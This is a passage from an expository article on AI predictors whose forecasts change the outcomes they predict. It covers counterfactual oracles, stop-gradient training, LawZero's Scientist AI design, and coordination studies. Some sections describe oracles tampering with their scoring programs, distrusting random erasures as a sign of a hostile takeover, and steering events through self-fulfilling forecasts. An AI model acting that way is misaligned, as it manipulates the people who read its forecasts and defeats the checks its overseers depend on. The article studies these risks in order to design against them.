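*o* = 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × (4.2 + 0.6*o*),

which gives *o* ≈ 9.98. The forecast has moved most of the way from the baseline of 6 to the self-consistent 10.5.

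In the example of the 100 firms, two outcomes also become possible again. If one oracle publishes a forecast above 40, the other learns that 95 firms usually adopt the standard even when its own answer is hidden, so it forecasts 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 95 = 90.75. That forecast is also above 40, so the two forecasts sustain each other. Two forecasts of 10 would be equally stable. Neither oracle is rewarded for influencing the firms, but their joint history now determines whether 10 or 95 firms adopt the standard.

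One remedy is for all the oracles to use the same random draw, so that they withhold their answers together. A commenter on the post about random selection of training episodes points out that without this coordination the oracles would learn from one another. A shared draw would restore the answers of 6 and 10, but rival companies would have to agree on which questions count as the same and withhold their answers at the same moments.

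Even this would not cover other systems that predict the hidden answer. If other models try to anticipate the oracle's answer, and people read their predictions, the hidden answer again affects the outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines how to get safe answers from systems that predict text or observations, describes this problem. It concludes that ignoring the direct effects of a prediction is probably not enough, and that the model should predict a world with no powerful AI systems.

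### Which unread world?

Heitzig objects that anyone who has read the answer no longer lives in a world where nobody reads it. Designers who accept that drawback must still decide which version of that world the oracle should predict, because people may look for a substitute when an answer is hidden.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the oracle exists and people have asked it a question, but this particular answer stays hidden. That situation is close to the real one and sometimes occurs, and in it people turn to other oracles.

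The oracle could instead predict a world in which it does not exist. But Rubi and Johannes note that an important question is evidence that people want an oracle. Without this one, they would probably build another and ask it. The oracle would then have to predict what its replacement would say, and the replacement would face the same problem. This chain of predictions can end at a self-consistent forecast, even if only one oracle actually exists.

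Assuming a world where nobody can build an oracle stops the chain, but that world differs more from ours. Rubi and Johannes suggest that researchers there might still produce useful work on AI safety, though not good policies for delaying the release of advanced AI. It is hard to say what such a world would exclude, since ordinary software and even people make self-fulfilling forecasts. A random draw also can't produce training examples from such a world.

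As a compromise, they suggest replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a simple system that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle would then predict what happens when people read those probabilities. This stops the chain and keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but the real oracle's answer now depends on the fixed probabilities. For the 100 firms, a replacement that always forecast 60 would lead the real oracle to answer 95, while one that always forecast 30 would lead it to answer 10, so whoever chose the replacement would also choose which forecast the firms receive.

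### Tampering with the draw or the score

An oracle might infer that an erasure is not random. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers asking a model to predict a world in which people ignore its output because of a random number. The model might treat this as evidence that a hostile AI has taken over the random number generator, and then predict a world that this AI controls.

The danger grows as honest erasures become rarer. Suppose an oracle thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a hostile AI controls the draw, and that such an AI would always cause an erasure. If honest erasures happen one time in twenty, learning of an erasure raises the chance to about 2 per cent. If they happen one time in 1,000, it rises to about 50 per cent. Making erasures rarer lets people read more answers but makes each erasure look more suspicious. Training on real erasures should correct a mistaken suspicion,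 because the outcomes would come from an ordinary world, but a system that only imagines the erasure gets no such correction.

An oracle might also tamper with its scoring system. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that players have made *Super Mario* run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, which in principle would let an AI player rewrite its own score. The post about random selection argued at first that a counterfactual oracle could not do this if a simple, secure program compared its stored answer with an outcome obtained independently. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner replied that the program is still a physical system that the oracle might affect. He thinks that even if the program is hard to hack, people are still "running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

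The post's author later revised the original view. A safe oracle would try to bring its answer close to the truth and treat the truth as something it cannot change. Training might instead produce an oracle that tries to lower the number the scoring program computes, or one that would change the outcome to match its answer. As long as no tampering succeeds during training, nobody can tell these oracles apart by their scores.

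Others in the discussion replied that gradient descent would not push a model towards tampering that never happens in training. One participant said that most common learning methods are known to converge, at least roughly, on doing well within each training episode. Another argued that a model might still end up optimizing for later questions because training finds such models more easily. They therefore disagree mainly about what kind of model training produces, and a better random draw would not resolve that.

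### Self-fulfilling answers that training never rewarded

A capable model may discover, without being trained to, that some answers would make themselves true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that historical data probably contain examples of people reasoning about how predictions will affect events. A model could learn this reasoning and later apply it to its own predictions, looking for a forecast that would come true once people had read it.

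Erasure training defends against this better than historical data do. If an oracle forecast 10.5 for the company with a baseline of 6, it would be wrong by 4.5 in every erasure, and training would push its answer down to 6. But for the 100 firms, designers couldn't use erasures to distinguish an oracle that predicts the baseline from one that looks for the lowest self-consistent forecast, because both would answer 10. To tell them apart, designers need training questions where publishing the baseline would make it false.

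Hiding the answer may also fail if the model reasons about systems similar to itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a model that expects other models with similar training to give nearly the same answer it does. Even if nobody reads its answer, people may read the other models' answers. The model might then do best by choosing an answer that would come true if all of them gave it.

Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that did not know it could affect the world. Erasure training is more likely to produce an oracle that knows people usually read its answers but has learned to predict what would happen if they didn't. Designers who wanted to keep the oracle from knowing about its influence would have to find and remove the relevant parts of the network, or censor everything in the training data that would let it infer its own existence. Even the fact that machines can make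 predictions might be enough for it to do so.

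## Can training remove any stake in what predictions cause?

A counterfactual oracle can learn only if some of its answers go unread. A no-influence objective lets people read every answer and instead changes what the system learns from the results.

### Correcting a forecast without crediting its effects

Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of a network's settings would affect its score, then adjusts the settings to improve the score. A change to a forecast can improve the score by bringing the forecast closer to the outcome or by influencing the outcome itself. A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code that leaves part of the calculation out, in this case the forecast's effect on the outcome. Training then moves the predictor's forecasts closer to what happened, without rewarding it for influencing what happened.

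The expected quadratic score is 1 − (*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* = *g*(*p*). If *g*′(*p*) is the slope of the reaction function, the expected score changes with *p* at the rate

−2(*p* − *q*)(1 − *g*′(*p*)) − (1 − 2*q*)*g*′(*p*).

A stop-gradient treats *q* as a constant, which leaves only

−2(*p* − *q*).

This is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the corrections stop only at a self-consistent forecast.

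In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent. At 0.9, the slope of the reaction function is 0.64 and the full rate of change of the expected score is 0.512, so a predictor that gets credit for its effects gains by forecasting above 0.9. A stop-gradient removes that credit, and the rate at 0.9 becomes zero. If the predictor first announced 1.00, a run would follow 94.6 per cent of the time, and training with the stop-gradient would bring the forecast down to 0.9.

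In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), Treutlein and Hudson proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, the forecasts that need no further correction are exactly the self-consistent ones. They also describe the process as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the forecast that best fits the oracle's beliefs, and the other updates those beliefs to fit what the forecast would cause. The game is in equilibrium only at a self-consistent forecast.

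The starting point largely determines which self-consistent forecast the predictor reaches. If the newspaper's AI first announces a 0.5 chance of a run, the true chance becomes 0.476. If it then announces 0.476, the true chance becomes 0.446, and the forecasts keep falling until they reach 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the true chance becomes 0.718, and the forecasts climb to 0.9. The forecast of 0.6 is unstable because the reaction function has a slope of 1.225 there. Treutlein and Hudson proved that a predictor will converge to a self-consistent forecast if the slope there is below 1, provided it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. In this example, the bank ends up with either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of a run, and the training does not favour the lower one.

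Developers can train this way without knowing the reaction function. After each outcome, they can calculate which forecast would have scored better given what happened, and adjust the predictor towards it. But if they have the predictor try various forecasts and reinforce those followed by high scores, as in much of reinforcement learning, they also reward it for the effects of its forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over training settings can also reward these effects. If developers keep the settings with the lowest accumulated loss, they favour learning methods that bypass the stop-gradient, as population-based training did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

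A prediction market can weaken the motive without a stop-gradient. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, traders submit forecasts, and the public sees only an average weighted by each trader's capital. A trader with 1 per cent of the weight has a hundredth of a lone forecaster's influence. Under the quadratic score, and with the same reaction function, the limit on how far that trader's best forecast can depart from the truth is also a hundredth as large. If every trader has little weight, the market settles close to a self-consistent forecast, but there may be several such forecasts.

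These results describe what training rewards, but a network may generalise differently. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its own answer and the world. They wrote that no known training method makes such an oracle more likely, and that even such an oracle might arrive at a self-consistent forecast, because predicting a copy of itself can set off a chain of predictions, just as predicting its own replacement can.

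### A dataset that the answers cannot change

A stop-gradient predictor that learns while in use still learns from outcomes its own forecasts helped cause. The Scientist AI design removes such outcomes from the training run. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing the design. Bengio and colleagues set out the formal case for it in July 2026.

The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating stated prior beliefs on that dataset. For any question that has some chance of arising under the prior and the dataset, the target is a single number that does not depend on what anyone wants to happen or on what would happen if people read it.

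LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can forecast that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. If his predictions were scored only on matches already played, losing a future match would not improve his score.

Under the design, the training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions must also not favour a Predictor because of what its answers have caused, are expected to cause or could usefully cause. Developers may compare saved versions only on measures calculated from the fixed dataset. If they later observe the effects of published answers, they may add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a new training run. Suppose a forecast of 10 leads ten firms to adopt the shared standard. If the new dataset records both the forecast and the result,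 the next Predictor can learn what follows a forecast of 10 without concluding that ten firms would adopt the standard whatever the forecast.

The dataset holds no outcomes for questions about the future, so the Predictor must derive those answers from what it has learned about causes. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training loss into two parts, one for explaining the dataset and one for deriving forecasts from those explanations, with a stop-gradient between them. The stop-gradient keeps the loss on forecasts from altering the explanations, so the Predictor's beliefs about investors come only from the dataset. Without it, training might push the Predictor to believe that investors follow forecasts more closely than the data show, because such investors are easier to predict.

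This relies on the assumption that the causes at work in the future already operated in the past. That is plausible for physical laws, but it is a stronger assumption for readers' reactions to a new and unusually trusted oracle, since nobody has read its forecasts before. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

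### Asking what would follow each possible answer

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a dilemma for any predictor whose answers affect what it predicts. If it ignores the effects of its answers, it will make systematic errors, but if it takes them into account, it may have an incentive to choose answers that make themselves come true. They propose to avoid both problems by training the predictor on questions of the form "If you were to answer *q*, what would the probability of the event be?" Each question specifies *q*, so the predictor never chooses it during training.

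Bengio and colleagues express such questions with an intervention, a standard device in the study of causes. An intervention means setting a quantity to a chosen value and working out what follows, without treating that value as evidence about what came before. If people learned that a good predictor had forecast 95 adopters, they might infer that many contracts had been signed. If someone instead sets the answer to 95, it is no evidence about contracts and affects only what happens after people read it.

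For the 100 firms, the Predictor should reply that 10 would adopt after a forecast of 10 or 30, and 95 after a forecast of 60 or 95. These replies trace out the reaction function, and each question has one correct answer even though the situation has two self-consistent forecasts. The Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, then looks for values of *q* that satisfy

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*)),

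where *Q* is the Predictor's probability for the event *y* given the circumstances *x*, and "do" marks the intervention. This is the condition *p* = *g*(*p*), with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction function.

The Predictor can also answer a question that does not specify what will be published, but its answer may be unsuitable for publication. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the Scaffold publishing 10 or 95. The expected number of adopters is then 52.5. That estimate is sound if kept private, but if the Scaffold published it, 95 firms would adopt.

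Hypothetical questions take the choice away from the Predictor, but its errors can still determine the result. If it wrongly replied that a forecast of 95 would lead only 30 firms to adopt, the Scaffold would find 10 as the only self-consistent forecast and publish it. Ten firms would then adopt, matching the forecast, so nobody would discover the mistake. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, evaluating these hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

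### Defining the absence of a stake

A ban on rewarding effects applies to the training code. Bengio and colleagues also define a mathematical property that a predictor with no stake in the future would have, and they do so by relabelling equally likely futures.

The simplest case is a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. Suppose we swap "heads" and "tails" in every description of the future and leave the past unchanged. The two results are equally likely, so the swap does not change the probability of any future. A predictor with no preference between the results should give the same answers after the swap, so it should give each result a probability of one half. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly define goal-directedness as a preference that breaks a symmetry between outcomes when all else is equal.

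In general, let σ be any relabelling that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question it can answer both before and after relabelling,

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*).

The Bayesian posterior is invariant under the relabelling because it is a ratio of prior probabilities, calculated from the dataset, and the relabelling changes neither those probabilities nor the dataset. But a useless predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also invariant, so invariance does not imply accuracy.

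A newly initialised network will almost certainly lack the property, because its random errors will favour some outcomes over others. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to have the property, rather than every Predictor it produces along the way. The training objective must give a Predictor and its relabelled version the same loss, and each update must treat the two alike.

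Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective with a preference about outcomes would fail this test. Suppose two Predictors, A and B, are equally accurate, and two events are equally likely. Publishing A's answers makes the first event more likely, and publishing B's makes the second more likely. The objective scores A higher because it favours the first event. If the labels of the events are swapped, the relabelled version of B makes the favoured event more likely, so the objective must score it above the relabelled version of A. But an invariant objective gives each Predictor the same score before and after relabelling, so the ranking cannot reverse. Bengio and colleagues present this as an informal argument and leave the exact relation between the ban and the mathematical property to future work.

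The definition barely constrains how a Predictor treats many outcomes that people care about. A bank's recovery and its collapse are rarely equally likely, and each changes much else in the world, so swapping their names would not usually preserve the prior. The relabellings that Bengio and colleagues can guarantee act on finer randomness, such as future coin tosses. Their list also includes swaps between self-consistent forecasts of equal prior probability, which would stop an invariant Predictor from favouring either one. But in the example of the 100 firms, nothing suggests that forecasts of 10 and 95 would be equally probable.

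### A random walk that follows the forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor publishes a probability that the next step will go right, and that forecast becomes the true probability, within limits of ¼ and ¾. Any forecast within those limits is therefore self-consistent, so a Predictor could steer the marker without ever publishing a false probability.

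The relevant relabelling is a mirror image that swaps left with right. It also turns position 3 into position −3, and a published forecast of 0.7 into one of 0.3. An invariant Predictor must therefore give the same chance of a step right at 3 as of a step left at −3. If *b*(*z*) is the amount by which its forecast of a step right at position *z* exceeds one half, then

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

The bias must be equal and opposite on the two sides, and at 0 it must be zero.

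This rules out steering the marker to +5. To steer it there from any position, the Predictor would have to push right at both −3 and 3, since both are below 5. But the mirror rule requires it to push left at −3 if it pushes right at 3. The table gives the forecast of a step right under three ways of steering.

| Position | Steer to +5 | Steer to 0 | Steer to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
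| −7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Allowed by the mirror rule? | No | Yes | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues state two limits. The first is that the rule does not protect against steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. This steering can be strong. After 100 fair steps, the marker's position has a standard deviation of 10. If the Predictor instead gives each step a ¾ chance of going back towards 0, the marker will end within two steps of 0 about 96 per cent of the time.

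The other limit is that the protection is weaker when an outcome has fewer equally likely alternatives. In the last column of the table, the Predictor cannot favour +5 over −5, but it can still keep the marker near one or the other. In a second example, the marker moves around a circle and a random shift makes every position equally likely, so an invariant Predictor cannot drive the marker to any particular position. The protection also depends on whether the Predictor's questions can express the alternatives, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat but do not analyse.

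The result also depends on the prior, because the mirror argument assumes that each possible set of published forecasts is as likely as its mirror image before training. If it were already certain under the prior that published forecasts would steer the marker to +5, the Bayesian posterior would predict that outcome and still count as invariant.

### What Bengio and colleagues prove and what they assume

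Besides the invariance of the posterior, Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if publishing its answers, after safety checks, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. The limit is

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share by. If one in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the share by at most 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

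The proof assumes that *C* is finite and then needs only short algebra. The limit is useful only if *C* × *R* is small, and nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and a Predictor wrongly judges every turn safe. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and errors in one network may share a cause. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, but an accidental correlation could still favour them.

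The argument from coordinated errors is weaker for self-fulfilling forecasts. A single published number might be enough to cause a bank run, and the run could make that number correct, leaving no error. Protection then depends on the Scaffold's safety check and on how the Scaffold chooses among the forecasts.

The case also assumes that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior, and that the prior and the dataset were not built to favour some outcome. Bengio and colleagues have not shown that the stop-gradient between explanations and forecasts is enough to satisfy the formal definition. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact, the situation that causes difficulty for counterfactual oracles.

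As of December 2026, LawZero appears to have published no test of a trained Scientist AI Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March that the work was under way and they would evaluate each component in turn. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the July paper as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

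Researchers could test the claim that dangerous networks are rare by training many networks, grouping them by loss and searching each group. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately, although the Predictor itself is meant to start from random settings. Neither experiment would directly test the Predictor's replies to the hypothetical questions. To do that, researchers would need situations where they could publish different forecasts and compare what followed with those replies.

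### The choice that remains

If the design works as intended, the Predictor has no motive to prefer 95 adopters to 10, or a bank's recovery to its collapse. But in the case of the 100 firms, it correctly reports that a forecast of either 10 or 95 would come true if published, so the Scaffold cannot choose between them on accuracy.

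## When does a self-fulfilling forecast help people coordinate?

The choice between 10 and 95 adopters matters because the 100 firms face a coordination problem, in which each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A firm that would gladly adopt the standard alongside 94 others cannot tell whether they will, but it can learn this from a forecast it trusts. A warier firm will also ask whether the others have read the forecast and believe it, so it helps if the forecast is public.

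### Focal points and shared signals

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a man who loses his wife in a department store. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They can still meet if one place strikes them both as obvious. Such a place is a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect each other to choose it. Schelling asked an informal sample of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

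An announcement can create a focal point where none existed. A sign in a store telling separated couples to meet at the information booth lets them find each other, even if they would have preferred to meet somewhere else. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people must divide $16 that one lost and the other found. The owner has offered a $2 reward and the finder has demanded half. Each must now write down a claim, and they get nothing if the claims add up to more than $16. A mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, tells each that the other has heard the same suggestion, and leaves. All 15 people who answered this puzzle followed the suggestion. The mediator had no power over either side, but neither had a better guess about what the other would claim.

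Schelling stressed that such solutions are often arbitrary and need not be fair. In one game, two players each choose heads or tails and win only if they match. If both choose heads, player A gets $3 and player B gets $2. If both choose tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3. Of 22 people in each role, 16 As and 15 Bs chose heads. If we pair every A with every B, the As average $1.66 and the Bs $1.25. Choosing at random would have given each side an average of $1.25, so the As received almost all of the gain from coordination.

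A shared random signal can divide the gain more evenly. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two people each go to a cafeteria at noon or at one o'clock. If they choose the same time, both get a payoff of 0. If they choose different times, the one who goes at noon gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they cannot communicate and both follow the same rule, then in equilibrium each goes at noon two times in three, they choose the same time five times in nine, and each averages 0.67. If a coin toss that both can see decides who goes at noon, each averages 1.5, and neither would gain by ignoring the coin.

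The coin toss produces a correlated equilibrium, a term the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. People act on signals from a common random source, and nobody gains by departing from their own signal. In the general version, each person may see only their own signal. A forecast that everyone reads is more like the coin toss, since everyone gets the same signal. Geiger and colleagues think a forecasting system might be able to announce correlated equilibria, but they have not worked out how.

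### Why a correct forecast puts its readers in equilibrium

Geiger and colleagues study an assistant that forecasts how crowded a shared facility will be. Its users choose among "slots", such as times of day at one cafeteria or roads to the same town. The assistant learns from past crowding but has no data on what the users want. It publishes a probability for each possible pattern of crowding, and each user picks the slot that would be best for them if those probabilities were right.

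The first theorem is that when the forecast is self-consistent, the users' choices form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among people with incomplete information about one another. This is because each user has picked the best slot given the crowds in the forecast. If those crowds then form, each user has also picked the best slot given what everyone else is doing, which is the definition of equilibrium.

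In the standard theory, players reach such an equilibrium by reasoning about one another's preferences, and they know how likely each set of preferences is. The assistant's users only need to read the forecast and know their own preferences.

The converse holds for a strict equilibrium, in which every user has a single best choice. If the assistant announces the crowds that this equilibrium would produce, every user makes that choice and the forecast comes true. If a user finds two slots equally good, the forecast might fail, because that user may not pick the slot they would have picked in the equilibrium.

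The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- Users believe the forecast and act on it. Geiger and colleagues call this a pragmatic first step. They add that once the forecasts are correct, a user who ignored them would be giving up a best choice, so trust is then reasonable.
- The forecast covers everything about other people that matters to a user, and the user's own choice does not change that part of the outcome. A diner who only wants a short queue fits this assumption. A diner who wants to sit with a particular friend does not, because the length of the queue doesn't reveal when the friend will come.
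- Users know no more about one another than the public information reveals. A student who knows that her whole class will finish early could improve on the forecast, and would do better not to follow it.

A second theorem shows that a self-consistent forecast exists even when the assistant sees only total numbers. The proof treats the users as a continuous range of types with different preferences, in a mix that varies at random. Because users differ, a small change in the forecast moves only some of them, so the crowd can split between slots instead of all leaving the busy one together, as identical users would.

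Geiger and colleagues warn that an equilibrium can still be inefficient. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a motorway that always takes 61 minutes and a country road that takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it. Even with all 100 drivers on it, the country road takes only 60 minutes, so every driver prefers it. The only self-consistent forecast is that all 100 will use it, and everyone spends an hour driving. If half of them took the motorway, the average trip would last 45.5 minutes. But if the assistant forecast an even split, drivers would expect the country road to take 30 minutes and all choose it. No forecast can bring about the better outcome, because some drivers would have to act against their own interests.

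They chose accuracy as the assistant's goal partly because the assistant can measure it. To maximise the users' welfare, it would need to know their preferences, which are hard to infer from crowd sizes. They mention that an assistant pursuing accuracy might learn to publish poor forecasts for a while to drive its users away, if people without a forecast were easier to predict. Their loss measures how far the forecast is from the probabilities that result from publishing it, because an ordinary squared error might be lower for a forecast that is not self-consistent, a problem that Oesterheld and colleagues later analysed.

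### Why a forecast of the unread world fails with crowding

When people want to avoid a crowd, a forecast of what they would do without it can make the crowding worse. Suppose 400 people eat at a cafeteria each day, at noon or at one o'clock, and that 320 come at noon if they read no forecast. If they read that *p* people will come at noon, the number who do is

*g*(*p*) = 200 − 1.5(*p* − 200),

but never below 0 or above 400. The only self-consistent forecast is 200.

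The baseline forecast is 320 people at noon. If the cafeteria publishes that figure, people head for the hour that looks quiet, so only 20 come at noon and 380 come at one. Without a forecast, the average diner is one of 272 people eating in the same hour. That number is 362 with the baseline forecast and 200 with the self-consistent forecast.

Publishing the previous day's attendance as each day's forecast does not help either. Geiger and colleagues show that in the simplest case, with two users and two slots, both users switch slots together every day. Averaging past attendance is no better, because the assistant would then forecast an even chance that both come early or both come late, although a forecast of one user in each slot would have come true.

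Their remedy, an algorithm called Expodamp, moves the forecast only part of the way towards the latest outcome:

new forecast = old forecast + *α* × (old outcome − old forecast).

The table applies both methods to the 400 diners, with *α* = 0.3 for Expodamp. Numbers are rounded to whole people.

| Day | Forecast for noon: previous day's attendance | People who come at noon | Forecast for noon: Expodamp | People who come at noon |
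|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 20 | 320 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 230 | 155 |
| 3 | 400 | 0 | 208 | 189 |
| 4 | 0 | 400 | 202 | 197 |

Geiger and colleagues prove that the method converges on the self-consistent forecast when people's reactions are linear and noiseless and *α* is not too large. In this example, any *α* between 0 and 0.8 works, and 0.4 would give the right forecast on the second day. The best value depends on how strongly people react, so the assistant has to learn from what happens after people read its forecasts. A system trained only on unread forecasts lacks this information.

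### The cafeteria trial

Geiger and colleagues tested Expodamp in a campus cafeteria with about 400 users a day. Each morning a web app published a forecast of the queue at 18 times of day. For 35 days, Expodamp produced the forecast. For another 35 days, the forecast was the average of all the queues so far, which treats the queues as if the forecasts had no effect on them. The mean squared error was 69.56 with Expodamp, about 6 per cent lower than the 74.25 with the average.

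This is weak evidence for the theory. Only 15 to 45 people used the app each day, roughly 4 to 11 per cent of the diners, although they may have passed the forecast on to others. The two methods ran in different periods, so a change in the diners' habits could explain the difference. Expodamp also gives more weight to recent days, which would make it more accurate if habits were drifting, even if nobody read the forecast. The trial measured only how accurate the forecasts were, not whether anyone waited less or whether the diners came closer to an equilibrium.

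### French planning as a shared forecast

After the Second World War, the French government tried to coordinate its economy partly through published forecasts. In 1946 it set up a planning office under Jean Monnet, who blamed the weakness of the prewar economy on pessimistic businessmen and hoped published targets would encourage them to invest. The office's plans were "indicative", meaning they mostly gave firms information and goals instead of orders. Commissions of employers, workers, experts and civil servants prepared forecasts for each industry, and the planning office adjusted the forecasts until they were consistent with one another.

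Caldari (2024), in *Uncertainty and Planning*, describes the reasoning of Pierre Massé, who ran the office from 1959. Each firm plans its investments around what it expects others to buy and produce, and the plans of separate firms may be inconsistent. Current prices are little help, since they don't cover goods that firms will sell years later. Massé therefore saw the plan as an "uncertainty reducer". If steelmakers and their customers worked from the same forecast, for example, the steelmakers could build capacity that the customers would use.

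The record does not show how much the forecasts themselves achieved. The state also influenced firms through taxes, subsidies, price controls and credit, so a firm that followed the plan may have believed the forecast or may just have wanted the subsidy. The First Plan set binding output targets for six sectors, including coal and steel, and the first four plans used "forecast" and "target" as synonyms. Many of the forecasts also failed. Growth in 1958 and 1959 fell far short of the Third Plan's target, and the planners had to revise it in 1960. Unexpected inflation forced the government to abandon many goals of the Fourth Plan in 1963. The encyclopedia entry *Indicative Planning* doubts that such planning did much for economic performance in France or Japan, particularly once they opened up to foreign trade and capital.

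The economist Vera Lutz, whose work Caldari discusses, raised a deeper objection. She argued that when many competing firms face an uncertain future, their expectations differ, and no honest summary of them yields a single consistent forecast. Planners can get one only if each industry acts as a single agent, as it would in a cartel. The economist Maurice Allais similarly warned in 1964 that French planning risked creating a monopolistic and corporatist economy. Caldari finds this fear less far-fetched than it seems, because the planners wanted large firms and organised representation by industry.

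### Central bank projections in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a published forecast from the effects of taxes and subsidies. Central banks publish projections of inflation and output partly to guide expectations, which affect the economy. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, divided 168 students into 24 small economies of seven. In every period, each student forecast the next period's inflation and output gap (how far output is above or below its normal level). A computer calculated the current state of the economy from the median forecasts and a random shock. Students earned more for accurate forecasts, and each group played two rounds of 30 periods.

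Six groups saw no projections, and six saw projections of interest rates. Another six saw projections of inflation and output that assumed everyone forecast rationally. These projections were self-consistent on average, because a student who expected the others to follow them would do best to follow them too. The last six saw projections of inflation and output that assumed people partly extrapolate from the previous period, as students without guidance had done in an earlier experiment. These projections would have been wrong even if everyone had followed them.

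The table shows how much output and inflation varied in the second round, when the students had experience. A value of 1 means they varied as much as they would have if everyone had forecast rationally.

| Projections that students saw | Variability of output | Variability of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| Interest rates | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Inflation and output, assuming rational forecasts | 0.97 | 1.04 |
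| Inflation and output, assuming backward-looking forecasts | 0.88 | 2.37 |

The projections that assumed rational forecasts brought both output and inflation close to the rational benchmark, although the reduction in inflation variability was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). Interest-rate projections worked when the shocks were mild but often failed when the shocks were larger, perhaps because students had to work out for themselves what the rates implied for inflation. The backward-looking projections, which were modelled on how people forecast without guidance, steadied output but made inflation much more variable. Many students adopted them as their own forecasts, which reinforced their backward-looking habits, and others responded by forecasting even larger swings in inflation.

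Publishing a self-consistent forecast made these economies steadier, but coordination was far from complete. In the groups with rational projections of inflation and output, 38 per cent of inflation forecasts and 25 per cent of output forecasts came within 0.05 percentage points of the projection. Without projections, only 11 and 6 per cent came that close to the same benchmark. None of the projections significantly reduced the students' forecast errors, and the backward-looking ones raised the typical error for inflation from about 0.29 percentage points to between 0.45 and 0.48. On average, projections reduced disagreement about output but increased it about inflation.

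Other experiments support the view that people follow projections partly because they expect others to. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* reports that people relied on a central bank's projections significantly less when they forecast alone and didn't need to anticipate other people. Projections that showed a spread of probabilities also led to larger errors and less trust than projections of a single number. In an experiment by Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi (2017), a central bank significantly influenced expectations by publishing an inflation projection for the next period.

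But a projection can do harm if only a few people follow it. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen describe earlier experiments in which inflation became steadier if many participants used the bank's interest-rate projections from the start. If only a few did, the projections caused confusion and expectations became less stable. Kryvtsov and Petersen (2020), in *Central Bank Communication that Works*, found that announcements about future policy affected individual forecasts less than simple announcements about what the bank had already done.

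### When public information makes people worse off

A public forecast can also do harm because everyone follows it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a model in which each person tries to match an unknown quantity, such as the true strength of the economy, and also tries to guess what others will do. Everyone sees one public signal, *y*, and each person also has a private signal, *x*. Let *α* be the precision of the public signal and *β* the precision of each private one, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that people put on matching one another. In the only equilibrium, each person chooses

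(*αy* + (1 − *r*)*βx*) / (*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*).

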